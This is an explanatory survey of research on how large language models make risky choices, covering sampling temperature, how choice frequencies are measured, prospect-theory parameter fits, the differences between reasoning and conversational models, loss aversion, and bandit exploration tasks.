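# How large language models make decisions, alone and with people

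## What counts as a decision by a language model and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it to predict the next word across very large collections of writing, then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. People use them to draft and summarise, and increasingly to choose which applicant to interview, which portfolio to hold or whether to refund a customer. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines decision-making as assessing several alternatives and choosing actions that fit a defined goal. One of its examples is a judge in Colombia who asked ChatGPT whether an autistic minor had to pay for his therapies, and then cited both the question and the answer in the ruling.

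The definition works well enough for people, but it doesn't specify what a researcher should observe in a model, where only the probabilities of possible next words and the resulting text are visible. Experiments therefore use a narrower definition, in which the prompt lists options and the model's decision is whichever one its output names.

### From prompt to choice

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps from a model's input to a recorded decision. The model takes in its context, meaning all the text so far, as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. When the text is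 complete, a parser, which is ordinary code, reads it and records option A, option B or an invalid answer.

The formula gives token i the probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where s is a token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters when a model samples its next word. Between two options only the gap in scores matters. Suppose A scores 1 higher than B and everything else in the vocabulary scores far lower. At temperature 1 the odds are e¹, about 2.7 to 1, and A comes up 73% of the time against 27% for B. At temperature 0.5 the same gap counts double. The odds become e², about 7.4 to 1, and the split is 88 to 12.

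At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually picks the top-scoring token instead. The same prompt can still produce different answers. Hydari and Iqbal explain that providers process many users' requests together, and the make-up of the batch can change the scores slightly, which is enough to change the answer when two tokens nearly tie.

A single draw can matter a good deal when the output triggers an action. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a model handling a refund dispute can look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 respectively. At temperature 1, it looks up the order 64% of the time and denies the request 2% of the time. At temperature 2, with the same scores, it denies the request 8% of the time.

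The way a parser reads a model's answer can also distort the result. Many earlier studies ignored the written answer and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first word of the reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this fails. The reply may open with "I believe", so that the label comes too late to count, or it may read "A possible answer could be C", where the "A" is an article. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that first-word probabilities and written answers disagreed in chat-tuned models even when the prompt forced the reply to start with an option letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared scores from the two methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The small model Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2 by its first word and 50.8 by its written answer, a gap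 of about twenty points that came only from how the output was read. Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored 53.2 and 53.6. These are old, small models, and the size of the gap will not carry over to current ones.

Newer designs try to get the model to answer with one of the permitted letters. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) began each model's answer with "I choose Option" and then measured how much probability the model gave to those letters. Most of the twelve models gave them nearly all of it, but Llama 3.1 70B gave them only 76%.

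### What choice frequency does and does not measure

The usual measure in this field is choice frequency, the share of repeated runs of the same prompt in which a model picks a given option. The formula shows that this frequency depends on the temperature as well as the score gap between the options, so it is unsafe to treat 90% as a strong preference and 60% as a weak one. The table gives the frequency of option A for three score gaps at three temperatures.

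| Score gap in favour of A | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 95% | 82% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 95% |

A frequency of 99.8% could come from a gap of 3 or a gap of 6, depending on the setting. Small samples make the gap even harder to infer. With the common ten runs per prompt, an option with a true frequency of 73% will usually be chosen between five and nine times, and several of the cells above will all show ten out of ten.

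Researchers can fix the temperature and report it, but differences between models are harder to control for. Buchanan and Foster show that the sampling formula is mathematically the same as the random utility model in economics, in which a chooser picks the option with the highest sum of a fixed value and a random shock. The scores correspond to the fixed values, and the temperature sets the size of the shock. They read the scores directly from seven models with public weights and estimated the same quantities for five commercial models from repeated answers. All the choices were between investment portfolios with a stated expected return and risk.

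An advantage worth one percentage point of return widens the score gap by an estimated 1.48 in Gemma 4 and 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 1, Gemma would therefore choose the better portfolio about 81% of the time and Llama about 51%. Llama's estimated aversion to risk is about twice Gemma's, but its scores are closer together, so someone who saw only the frequencies would conclude that it has almost no preference between the portfolios.

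The scores are not a fixed inner scale of value either. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two, the odds between the original pair shifted in every model. On an index where 1 means no shift, the results ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. The ranking of portfolios was much more stable, with few cycles in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The findings of *Utility Engineering* (2025) are consistent with this. Its estimates of what GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini prefer, based on ten answers per prompt, correlated above 0.99 across temperature settings. Uniformly stretching the scale doesn't change a correlation, so this result supports the relative positions of the preferences but provides little evidence about their absolute strength.

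*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits a formula of the same form to observed choices, with a parameter for how sharply they respond to differences in value. This parameter is easy to confuse with the sampling temperature, and one may affect the other, but the parameter is an estimate of behaviour, while the temperature is a software setting.

Averages across prompts can also hide a fixed rule. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave models a game whose payoffs, in one version, offered no reason to favour either action. Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first half of the time, so each made up 50% of the pooled choices, as it would if the model had chosen at random. He could detect the rule only because he had kept the results for the two listing orders separate.

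### What changes the choice besides the question

The account so far applies to a model that answers at once. If the model writes out its reasoning first, each word joins the context and changes the scores for what follows. The reasoning is itself sampled text, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, so two runs can reach the final letter by different arguments. A choice frequency then averages over those arguments, while a calculation from a single score gap describes only the last step, the choice of letter.

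Foster ran the same models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning made their answers less varied, despite the extra sampling. In one task he told each model to pick one letter with a stated probability, such as one in four, and the other letter otherwise. In trials where the two probabilities were unequal, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with reasoning off picked the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 answers, more than twice as often as the instructions implied. With reasoning on, it did so 46 times. The temperature was 1 in both cases. Temperature affects how randomly each word is drawn, but once a model has reasoned its way to B, the final draw is very likely to produce B.

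The system prompt, the text that a company deploying a model places before the conversation, works the same way. Users usually can't see it. The model stores a list of numbers for each candidate word, which stays constant after training. It condenses the context into a second list and scores each word by how closely the two lists match. Changing the system prompt changes the second list, and therefore the scores. If two products use the same model with different system prompts, the model receives a different prompt in each, even when users ask the same question.

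Training after the initial text prediction changes the model's stored numbers. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one cautious, and report that its choices then closely matched the targets. A developer can therefore set a model's attitude to risk, on purpose or by accident.

The largest such difference in the literature is between reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and conversational models, which are tuned for chat and answer without that step. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models, running each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Among the leading commercial and open models, choice frequencies correlated above 0.8 between models of the same kind and typically at about 0.6 or below between models of different kinds.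 Some of the open models came in pairs from the same family, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical variant, and in these pairs one model chose like the reasoning models and the other like the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that training in mathematical reasoning makes the difference, which is a reasonable guess, but a handful of pairs is too few to demonstrate it. The distinction has also become less clear since then. The three open models in Foster's study can answer either way with the same weights, so which kind of system they are depends partly on a setting.

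### Two standards for judging a choice

Researchers need a standard to judge whether a choice is good or bad. The oldest is expected value, the sum of an option's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing has an expected value of $70, so by this standard it is a better choice than a guaranteed $65.

Many sensible people would take the $65. Expected utility can account for their choice because it converts each outcome into its worth to the chooser before averaging. Buchanan and Foster use a simple version for portfolios, V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in percent, R is the average squared return and β is the investor's dislike of risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 15, and another has an expected return of 9% with a standard deviation of 35. For a nearly neutral investor with β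 = 0.0001, the values are 5.97 and 8.87, so the riskier portfolio is better. For a cautious investor with β = 0.0045, they are 4.83 and 3.12, so the safer one is better. Both investors' choices are rational under expected utility, but only the first investor's choice maximizes expected value.

So a researcher using expected utility can rarely call a single choice an error. The researcher needs many choices to check whether one attitude to risk could explain them all. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk averse, which is an error under expected value but a matter of taste under expected utility.

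The second standard is human behaviour. Ge and colleagues gave their gambles to 360 participants in the United States, and Li and colleagues recruited 360 people for their own tests. Because Ge and colleagues treat their participants as a single distribution, people and a model can produce the same figure while behaving differently. A human figure of 70% may mean that seven in ten people firmly prefer A, while 70% for a model means that a single system varies in its choice.

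The two standards conflict because people depart from expected value in regular ways. Prospect theory tries to capture these departures with a model in which losses weigh more than gains and probabilities are distorted. In the data of Ge and colleagues, human choices correlated only 0.14 with those of a pure maximiser of expected payoff, so no model could closely match both. This figure overstates the general conflict because, as they acknowledge, their gambles probably brought out the human departures. Which standard to use depends on the job. A firm that lets a model manage its stock wants high expected payoffs, while a market researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents wants it to reproduce human mistakes as well.

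### Alone, as an adviser, or jointly

Who makes the final choice also matters. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. The system may decide alone, as in a self-driving car that needs no human oversight. It may advise a person who decides, as when software flags possible abnormalities on a scan and a radiologist draws the conclusion. Or the system and the person may combine their judgements into a joint decision.

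Each arrangement calls for different evidence. When a model decides alone, the frequency of its choices under realistic prompts provides much of the evidence needed. When it advises, the outcome is the person's choice, so researchers have to compare people with and without the advice. For a joint decision, they also have to examine the rule for combining the judgements and test whether the pair does better than the person alone (augmentation) or than the better of the two (synergy). Servajean and Servajean add that calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, matters more when the model is an adviser or partner, because it must then convey its uncertainty as well as take it into account.

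They describe the three as landmarks on a continuum, and real cases fall in between. Li and colleagues mention a LinkedIn chatbot that helps recruiters draw up shortlists. The chatbot advises the recruiter, but if its advice means the recruiter never sees an applicant, the model has in effect decided alone about that applicant.

### How psychology experiments came to be run on models

Most of the evidence on how models decide alone comes from tests that psychologists designed for people. Researchers use these tests because they can control what each one measures. Li and colleagues argue that a medical benchmark mixes doubt about what the patient has with the known risks of each treatment, so a good score does not show which of the two the model handles well. A card game with set payoffs can isolate one of them.

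An essay in The Conversation describes poor early results on betting questions given to BERT, a Google language model from the generation before ChatGPT. When offered a coin toss in which heads wins a diamond and tails loses a car, the model picked tails about half the time. It did better after being shown a few worked examples, but its performance fell by more than 25% when the questions used cards or dice instead of coins.

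*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, set the pattern for much later work. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, 12 classic problems, written in words, at temperature 0. One was the Linda problem, in which people wrongly judge that a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. GPT-3 made the same mistake. It got six of the 12 problems right, and on the other six it made errors that people commonly make.

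Binz and Schulz then tested four versions of GPT-3 on over 13,000 gambles. Only the largest version did better than chance, and it still did worse than people. It showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had documented in people: its choices changed depending on whether outcomes were framed as gains or losses, it overvalued certain outcomes, and it gave too much weight to differences between small probabilities. It did well on a reward-learning task but failed a causal reasoning task.

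GPT-3 gave human-like answers to all 12 problems, a result that Binz and Schulz were the first to question. The problems are famous, and GPT-3's training text probably included them or close variants. Small changes to the wording produced odd answers. When told that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% green, GPT-3 gave a 20% probability that a cab in an accident was black. Listing the four cards of a well-known logic puzzle in a different order turned a correct answer into a wrong one. These failures show that success on the original wording was weak evidence of reasoning, but they do not prove memorisation, since a model that processes wording unreliably would also make such errors. Later researchers therefore write new items. Li and colleagues reworded their tasks and redesigned the payoffs, and Ge and colleagues built gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them. New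 items reduce the risk that a model repeats memorised answers but cannot remove it, because the model may still recognise the type of problem.

The other main threat is that a result may hold for only one model version. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports tests on GPT-3 and notes that GPT-4 came out while the article was being written. The reading list *Individual decision lit* reproduces the abstracts of two studies that found differences between models. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) found that intuitive errors grew more human-like as OpenAI's models got larger, then largely vanished with ChatGPT. Yax, Anlló and Palminteri (2024) found that reasoning errors had almost disappeared in the most recent models they tested. So the claim that "language models get the Linda problem wrong" was true of some systems for a year or two.

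The best instruments also limit which models researchers can test. Reading scores directly requires public weights and a one-word answer, so in June 2026 Buchanan and Foster tested only models that do not reason before answering, including a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Foster notes that providers of commercial reasoning models return only summaries of the reasoning and do not disclose all the sampling settings. Researchers can still record exactly what they tested, as Li and colleagues do with dated identifiers such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so that later readers can tell which system a finding describes.

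## Choosing between risky options

A gamble with stated odds is the simplest risky decision a researcher can give a model. The model has nothing to learn or estimate, so if its choices depart from expected value, the cause must be how it treats the amounts, the odds or the wording, or an arithmetic mistake. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory from people's answers to such questions, and researchers now fit its formulas to language models' answers.

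### Prospect theory and a worked example

In prospect theory the chooser turns each amount into a subjective value and each probability into a decision weight, multiplies the two, and compares the totals. The value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

The exponent α sets the curvature. When it is below 1, doubling a sum less than doubles its value, which makes a chooser cautious about gains. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion. At λ = 2, a loss weighs twice as much as a gain of the same size.

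The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, the chooser uses the probabilities as stated. Below 1, the chooser gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

The choice rule then turns the difference in total value, U, into a probability of choosing option A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

Here β is the chooser's decisiveness and is unrelated to the β in the earlier portfolio formula. When β is near 0, the chooser is about equally likely to take either option, and when β is very high, it almost always takes the one it values more.

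A gamble with a 70% chance of $100 has an expected value of $70, which is more than a sure $60. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median estimates for people were α = 0.88 for the curvature of value, γ = 0.61 for probability weighting and λ = 2.25 for loss aversion. Under these estimates, the sure $60 has a value of 60^0.88, or about 36.7. The $100 has a value of 57.5, but the 70% chance gets a weight of only 0.534, so the gamble is worth about 30.7. A person with these parameters would therefore choose the sure $60, and would consider the gamble equal to a sure payment of about $49.

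The gamble has the lower value here because of how the person weights the odds. With γ at 1 and the same curvature, it would be worth 40.3, more than the alternative. The person takes the gamble about 35% of the time at β = 0.1 and about once in 400 choices at β = 1.

### Which models follow expected value

Ge and colleagues, who drew the line between reasoning and conversational models, built their whole experiment from three pairs of options.

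| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared with every payoff turned into a loss. Some prompts stated the odds, while others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same odds. The prompt asked for a letter alone, a letter with one sentence of explanation, or a letter with a brief mathematical explanation. Counting both listing orders, each of the 20 models received 324 questions. Of these, 288 used histories, so the overall results depend heavily on that format. The 360 human participants answered six questions each.

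Across these questions, the choice frequencies of the three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of a chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected value. The correlations for the four conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were all below 0.5. The conversational models correlated more strongly with the human answers than the reasoning models did, but the highest correlation was only 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, so they are "human-like" only by comparison. The two groups also remained distinct when the opening words of the prompt changed. In a check on eight models, reasoning models correlated 0.91 on average with each other and 0.31 with conversational ones.

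Swapping the order of the two options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Switching from gains to losses split the models the same way, and on both measures people looked more like the reasoning models. Much of the human result on gains and losses, which Ge and colleagues call surprising, may follow from how they score it. A chooser counts as consistent if it picks A for gains as often as it picks B for losses. A chooser that maximizes expected value does this, because making every payoff negative reverses the ranking. So does the typical person described by prospect theory, who takes the sure gain of 3,500 but gambles to avoid a sure loss of 3,500. Someone who takes the safe option both times, which expected utility theory permits, gets the worst possible score on that pair. The measure shows how far a chooser reverses its preferences, so a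 low score is not always a mistake.

### Histories, explanations and training

When the prompt showed past payoffs instead of odds, all seven leading models chose less like expected-value maximisers and more like people. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Open reasoning models, which are smaller, also shifted a lot. People, by contrast, chose more like expected-value maximisers when they saw past payoffs.

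The models' shift may be partly due to the difficulty of arithmetic. A model given a history of payoffs has to average each option's payoffs before it can compare the options, which is hard if it answers immediately. A shortage of memory is an unlikely cause, because even 100 payoffs take up a small part of what these models can read, and many of the models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

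Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to expected value, and asking for a mathematical explanation often produced a smaller shift. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, did worse with either kind of explanation than with none. Four reasoning models barely changed, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed markedly when asked for a mathematical explanation. Ge and colleagues did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it, although only an explanation written before the choice can influence it.

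The argument that mathematical training is the cause rests on the paired open models mentioned earlier, from the Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B families. Olmo's developers also publish copies saved at successive stages of training. When the odds were stated, Olmo-3-7B-Think's choices were already close to those that maximize expected value after the first stage, in which a model imitates worked examples, and the later stages added little. When the model was given histories instead, the later stages seem to have added more. Its fitted decisiveness for gains rose from about 22 after the first stage to 1,000, the maximum allowed, after the second.

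However, the conversational Olmo-3-7B started as a saved copy of the reasoning version and then went through conversational training. If the training that creates the pattern comes first, later training can evidently weaken it.

A reasoning version also differs in that it writes out its working when it answers. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models against four axioms of rational choice, including the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Models that generated reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more consistently. The training and the written working probably both contribute, but comparing the paired models alone can't separate their effects.

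### Preferences and beliefs

A risky choice can go wrong because the chooser misjudges the odds or because its preferences are inconsistent. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested for both with 16 questions, mostly classics from psychology. Ten concern beliefs and have a right answer based on probability or logic. The other six concern preferences and test whether the choices fit expected utility or a consistent attitude to time. The twelve models were a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, with "recent" meaning 2023 or 2024. Each model answered each question 100 times, at temperature 0.5 in the baseline.

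One preference question presents two scenarios in the same prompt. The first gives the chooser $1,000 and offers either a further $500 for certain or a 50% chance of a further $1,000. The second gives the chooser $2,000 and offers either a sure loss of $500 or a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both scenarios, the safe option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues score that pattern as human-like, choosing the safe option both times as rational, and anything else as "other".

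The table gives the percentage of rational answers followed by the percentage of human-like ones for the four large recent models.

| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcomes described as gains or losses | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Loss aversion | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| Probability weighting | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
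| Narrow framing (judging one decision in isolation) | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion (preferring known odds) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (extra impatience about the near future) | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

None of the four models gave a single human-like answer on probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that determined the outcome of the worked example. By contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions about beliefs, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five.

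Across model families, the large recent models were less likely to answer preference questions rationally than the older models (by 23 percentage points) and the smaller recent ones (by 33 points). They were more likely to answer belief questions rationally, by 41 points compared with the older models and 24 points compared with the smaller ones. The size comparison is shaky for OpenAI, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a small version of GPT-4 without a published parameter count. They suspect that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like and that more data improves beliefs, but did not test either idea.

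Two tasks closer to finance gave mixed support. In one, models looked at a chart of 40 past values and forecast the next ones over five rounds. The large models' short-term forecasts were close to the statistical ideal, but the smaller models overestimated how long recent values would persist, as people do. The large models also made this mistake when they forecast five steps ahead.

In the other task, models saw a stock's price chart and decided how much of an endowment to invest in it. People invest more when eye-catching parts of the chart show good returns. Bini and colleagues report that large models depend more on the returns in these parts than small models do, which they take as a sign of human-like preferences. But the small models' estimated dependence was zero or negative. Adding the reported difference to the small models' estimates gives about −0.002 for GPT-4, −0.008 for Gemini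 1.5 Pro and 0.017 for Claude 3 Opus, so only the Claude model leaned noticeably in the human direction.

Asking the model to choose rationally helped very little. One sentence telling it to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. A four-step guide to calculating expected utility did not improve answers further on the three prospect-theory questions. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human errors, with an instruction to avoid those errors, reduced the share of rational answers by about 29 points. The model may have copied the errors described, although Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload.

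### Whether the two studies conflict

One study finds that reasoning models stay close to expected value, and the other finds that more advanced models choose more like people. These findings can both be true because none of the twelve models in the second study is a reasoning model. Its "advanced" models are older models of the same kind as the first study's conversational group. Ge and colleagues also found that larger models tend to be both more human-like and closer to expected value than smaller ones. The two studies' results roughly agree for the models that are similar.

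A more important difference between the questions is that every pair in the table of gambles has one option with a higher expected value, while the two options in the question about $1,000 and $2,000 have the same expected value. The options are also equal in Kahneman and Tversky's original probability-weighting problem, which sets a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 against a sure 5. A model that calculated expected value perfectly would find a tie, and Bini and colleagues would call it rational, human-like or neither depending on how it broke the tie.

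Differences in scoring widen the gap between the two studies' results. Taking a sure gain but gambling when facing a loss counts as fully consistent in the first study and irrational in the second. Both scores are defensible, because the gains and losses in the first study are different outcomes, while those in the second are the same final sums described in two ways, so switching between them is inconsistent.

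Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on, gambled almost exactly when the gamble had the higher expected value. When they then offered it a choice between a 50% chance of winning and a bet with unknown odds but the same expected value, it strongly preferred the known odds. All four large models in the table above chose the known odds every time. This suggests that a model can follow expected value when the options differ in it and still prefer known odds, as people do, when they don't.

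Qwen3-4B did not resemble people on every task. It asked for less money to sell an object than it would pay to buy it, the reverse of what people do, and it required less compensation for longer waits. It is also a small model. Neither study gave the same 16 questions to current reasoning models, which would be the direct test.

### Loss aversion

People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The parameter λ measures the weight of losses relative to gains, with 1 meaning equal weight. The usual estimate for people is 2.25, and a recent meta-analysis puts it at about 1.96. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found much less loss aversion in nine chat models in June 2026. Each model simulated 30 participants, who each made 90 choices between a 50:50 gamble and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. The fitted λ ranged from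 0.88 to 1.59.

Most of the newer models followed expected value. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials where it was worth more than the sure amount and on at most 10% of those where it was worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less strictly, gambling on 83.5% and 10.8% of these trials, respectively. GPT-4o mini gambled on 53.6% of the trials where the gamble was worth less. When the two options were worth the same, eight of the nine models usually took the sure amount, showing a mild preference for safety.

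Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel, from −50 to 50. When each question came in its own prompt, most models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and losses of that size only about halfway down. Two models also rated all the outcomes together in one prompt, and those ratings were almost proportional to the money. The models' ratings did not reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did. A company that wants an agent to respect its customers' dislike of losses should therefore not rely on how the agent describes losses to predict what it will do.

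Wang, Liu and colleagues found that loss aversion also fell across successive OpenAI models (*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, 2026). They ran 30 sessions of a 90-trial gambling game with each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and compared the results with those of 747 people. GPT-3.5 was more loss averse than people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about as loss averse as people, and GPT-4.1 gave losses no more weight than gains. Although GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, its choices were estimated to be much less random and less loss averse.

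The trend may be partly due to newer models following instructions better. Wang and colleagues told players to maximise their points, and a player that follows this instruction should show no loss aversion. But Marks and Vollberg asked for the option the model "would prefer" and still found little loss aversion, which suggests that instruction-following isn't the whole explanation.

### Emotional prompts

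A few words about mood can overturn this careful behaviour. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to take on an emotion, then offered it choices between gambles and sure gains. Even a mild description of fear made it reject almost every gamble, whatever the odds. Anger made it gamble more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure gain. People also become more cautious when afraid and bolder when angry, but the effects are much smaller.

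The researchers then induced the emotions another way, by adding a pattern of numbers associated with fear or anger to the model's internal calculations. This produced smaller and less reliable changes than the prompt had, and the model continued to respond to the size of the payoff. When prompted, the model calmly worked out in writing what a frightened person would do and then did it, whereas the internal change made the written reasoning itself sound frightened.

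For anyone deploying a model, the prompt is the more worrying way to influence its choices because it requires no technical access. A persona written to make an assistant sound anxious or bold could change its financial choices. The detailed risk results come from one small model, so the size of the effect in a large commercial system is unknown.

### When fitted parameters mislead

Choice data often cannot support reading a fitted λ or α as a personality trait of the model, and loss aversion is the clearest case. Suppose the worked example becomes a choice between a 70% chance of losing $100 and a sure loss of $60. If curvature and weighting stay the same, the two options are worth −30.7λ and −36.7λ, so the gamble has the higher value at any λ above zero. The choice rule multiplies the difference by β, so λ and β affect the choice only through their product. A chooser with λ = 2.25 and β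 = 0.1 therefore behaves exactly like one with λ = 1 and β = 0.225, and the data cannot distinguish strong loss aversion from greater decisiveness.

Ge and colleagues ran into this problem because their questions never mix a gain and a loss in one gamble. They fitted the standard formulas and then a version that drops λ and estimates decisiveness separately for gains and losses. These are the two accounts of the same human answers to the questions with stated odds:

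| Version | Curvature α | Weighting γ | Loss aversion λ | Decisiveness β | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.04 | 0.13 | 66 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| Separate decisiveness | 0.87 | 0.79 | none | 96 for gains, 0.01 for losses | 0.004 |

In the first row, people barely distinguish between amounts, since with α at 0.04 a $1,000 prize is worth only 20% more than a $10 prize. In the second, their curvature and weighting look much like those of most models. Both rows have the same error, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either one. Even the near-zero decisiveness for losses is ambiguous, because the human answers are pooled.

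Parameters are also hard to estimate for very consistent models. GPT-5.1's headline curvature of 0.87 lies outside the 95% interval that Ge and colleagues report for it, 1.28 to 1.35, probably because several sets of values fit equally well. When decisiveness is high, α = 0.87 with γ = 0.81 predicts that the model will choose the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs. The same prediction follows from α = 1.33 with γ = 1.16, and from plain expected value, where both parameters are 1. The first set implies a value function that makes the model cautious about gains and the second implies one that makes it bold, but three pairs of options are too few to distinguish them. Ge and colleagues advise reading the parameters as rough descriptions, and the raw choice frequencies they report are safer evidence.

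Always rejecting gambles is just as uninformative. After the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B rejected every gamble that mixed a gain with a loss, so Tak and colleagues could not estimate λ. In their graph, they drew a line just above the most generous gamble it had rejected. More generous offers would have raised the line without any change in the model.

Better questions solve much of this problem. A gamble with a 50% chance of winning G and a 50% chance of losing L makes the chooser weigh a gain against a loss, and if value is roughly proportional to money, the chooser is indifferent when G = λL. The informative offers are those near that point. Marks and Vollberg therefore set half of the sure amounts in their gain-only and loss-only trials within about 20% of the gamble's expected value.

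In adaptive measurement, the researcher chooses each question based on the previous answers. Suppose the possible loss is $100 and λ is between 1 and 3, so the gain needed to accept the bet is between $100 and $300. The researcher first offers $200. If the model accepts, the next offer is $150, and if it refuses, $250. Each answer halves the range, so after five questions it is about $6 wide, which narrows λ to a range of about 0.06. A fixed list of five offers would leave a much wider range.

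This simple version assumes that every answer reflects the chooser's preference. One wrong answer puts all the later questions in the wrong range, and a conversational model that favours whichever option comes first will often give wrong answers. Repeating each question with the options in both orders helps, as does a statistical version that gives each answer a certain weight as evidence instead of using it to rule out half of the range. Each question should also start a new conversation, because earlier offers left in the model's context can change the preference the researcher is trying to measure.

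## Learning from outcomes and adapting to change

Most decisions don't come with stated odds. A firm with two suppliers learns how reliable each one is only by placing orders, and every order with the worse supplier costs money. Researchers study such problems with bandit tasks, named after slot machines. The player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it picks. Its choices therefore determine what it learns, unlike in the study by Ge and colleagues, which showed models ready-made payoff histories.

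The player therefore has to balance exploiting the option that has paid best so far against exploring the others in case one is better. The usual measure of success is regret, which *DORA Explorer* (2026) defines as

R = Tμ* − E[Σₜ μ(aₜ)]

where T is the number of rounds, μ* is the average payoff of the best option, μ(aₜ) is the average payoff of the option chosen in round t, and E marks an expected value. If the best option pays 10 on average and the other pays 7, a player who picks the worse one in five rounds has a regret of 15.

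### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Always taking the option with the highest average so far is risky, because a good option that pays badly on its first try may never get a second. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, deals with this by giving a bonus to options that the player has tried less often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, use this version:

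score = m + s × √(2 ln f(t) / N), where f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)²

For each option, m is the average payoff so far, s is the standard deviation of its payoffs and N is the number of times the player has chosen it. The round number is t. The player picks the option with the highest score.

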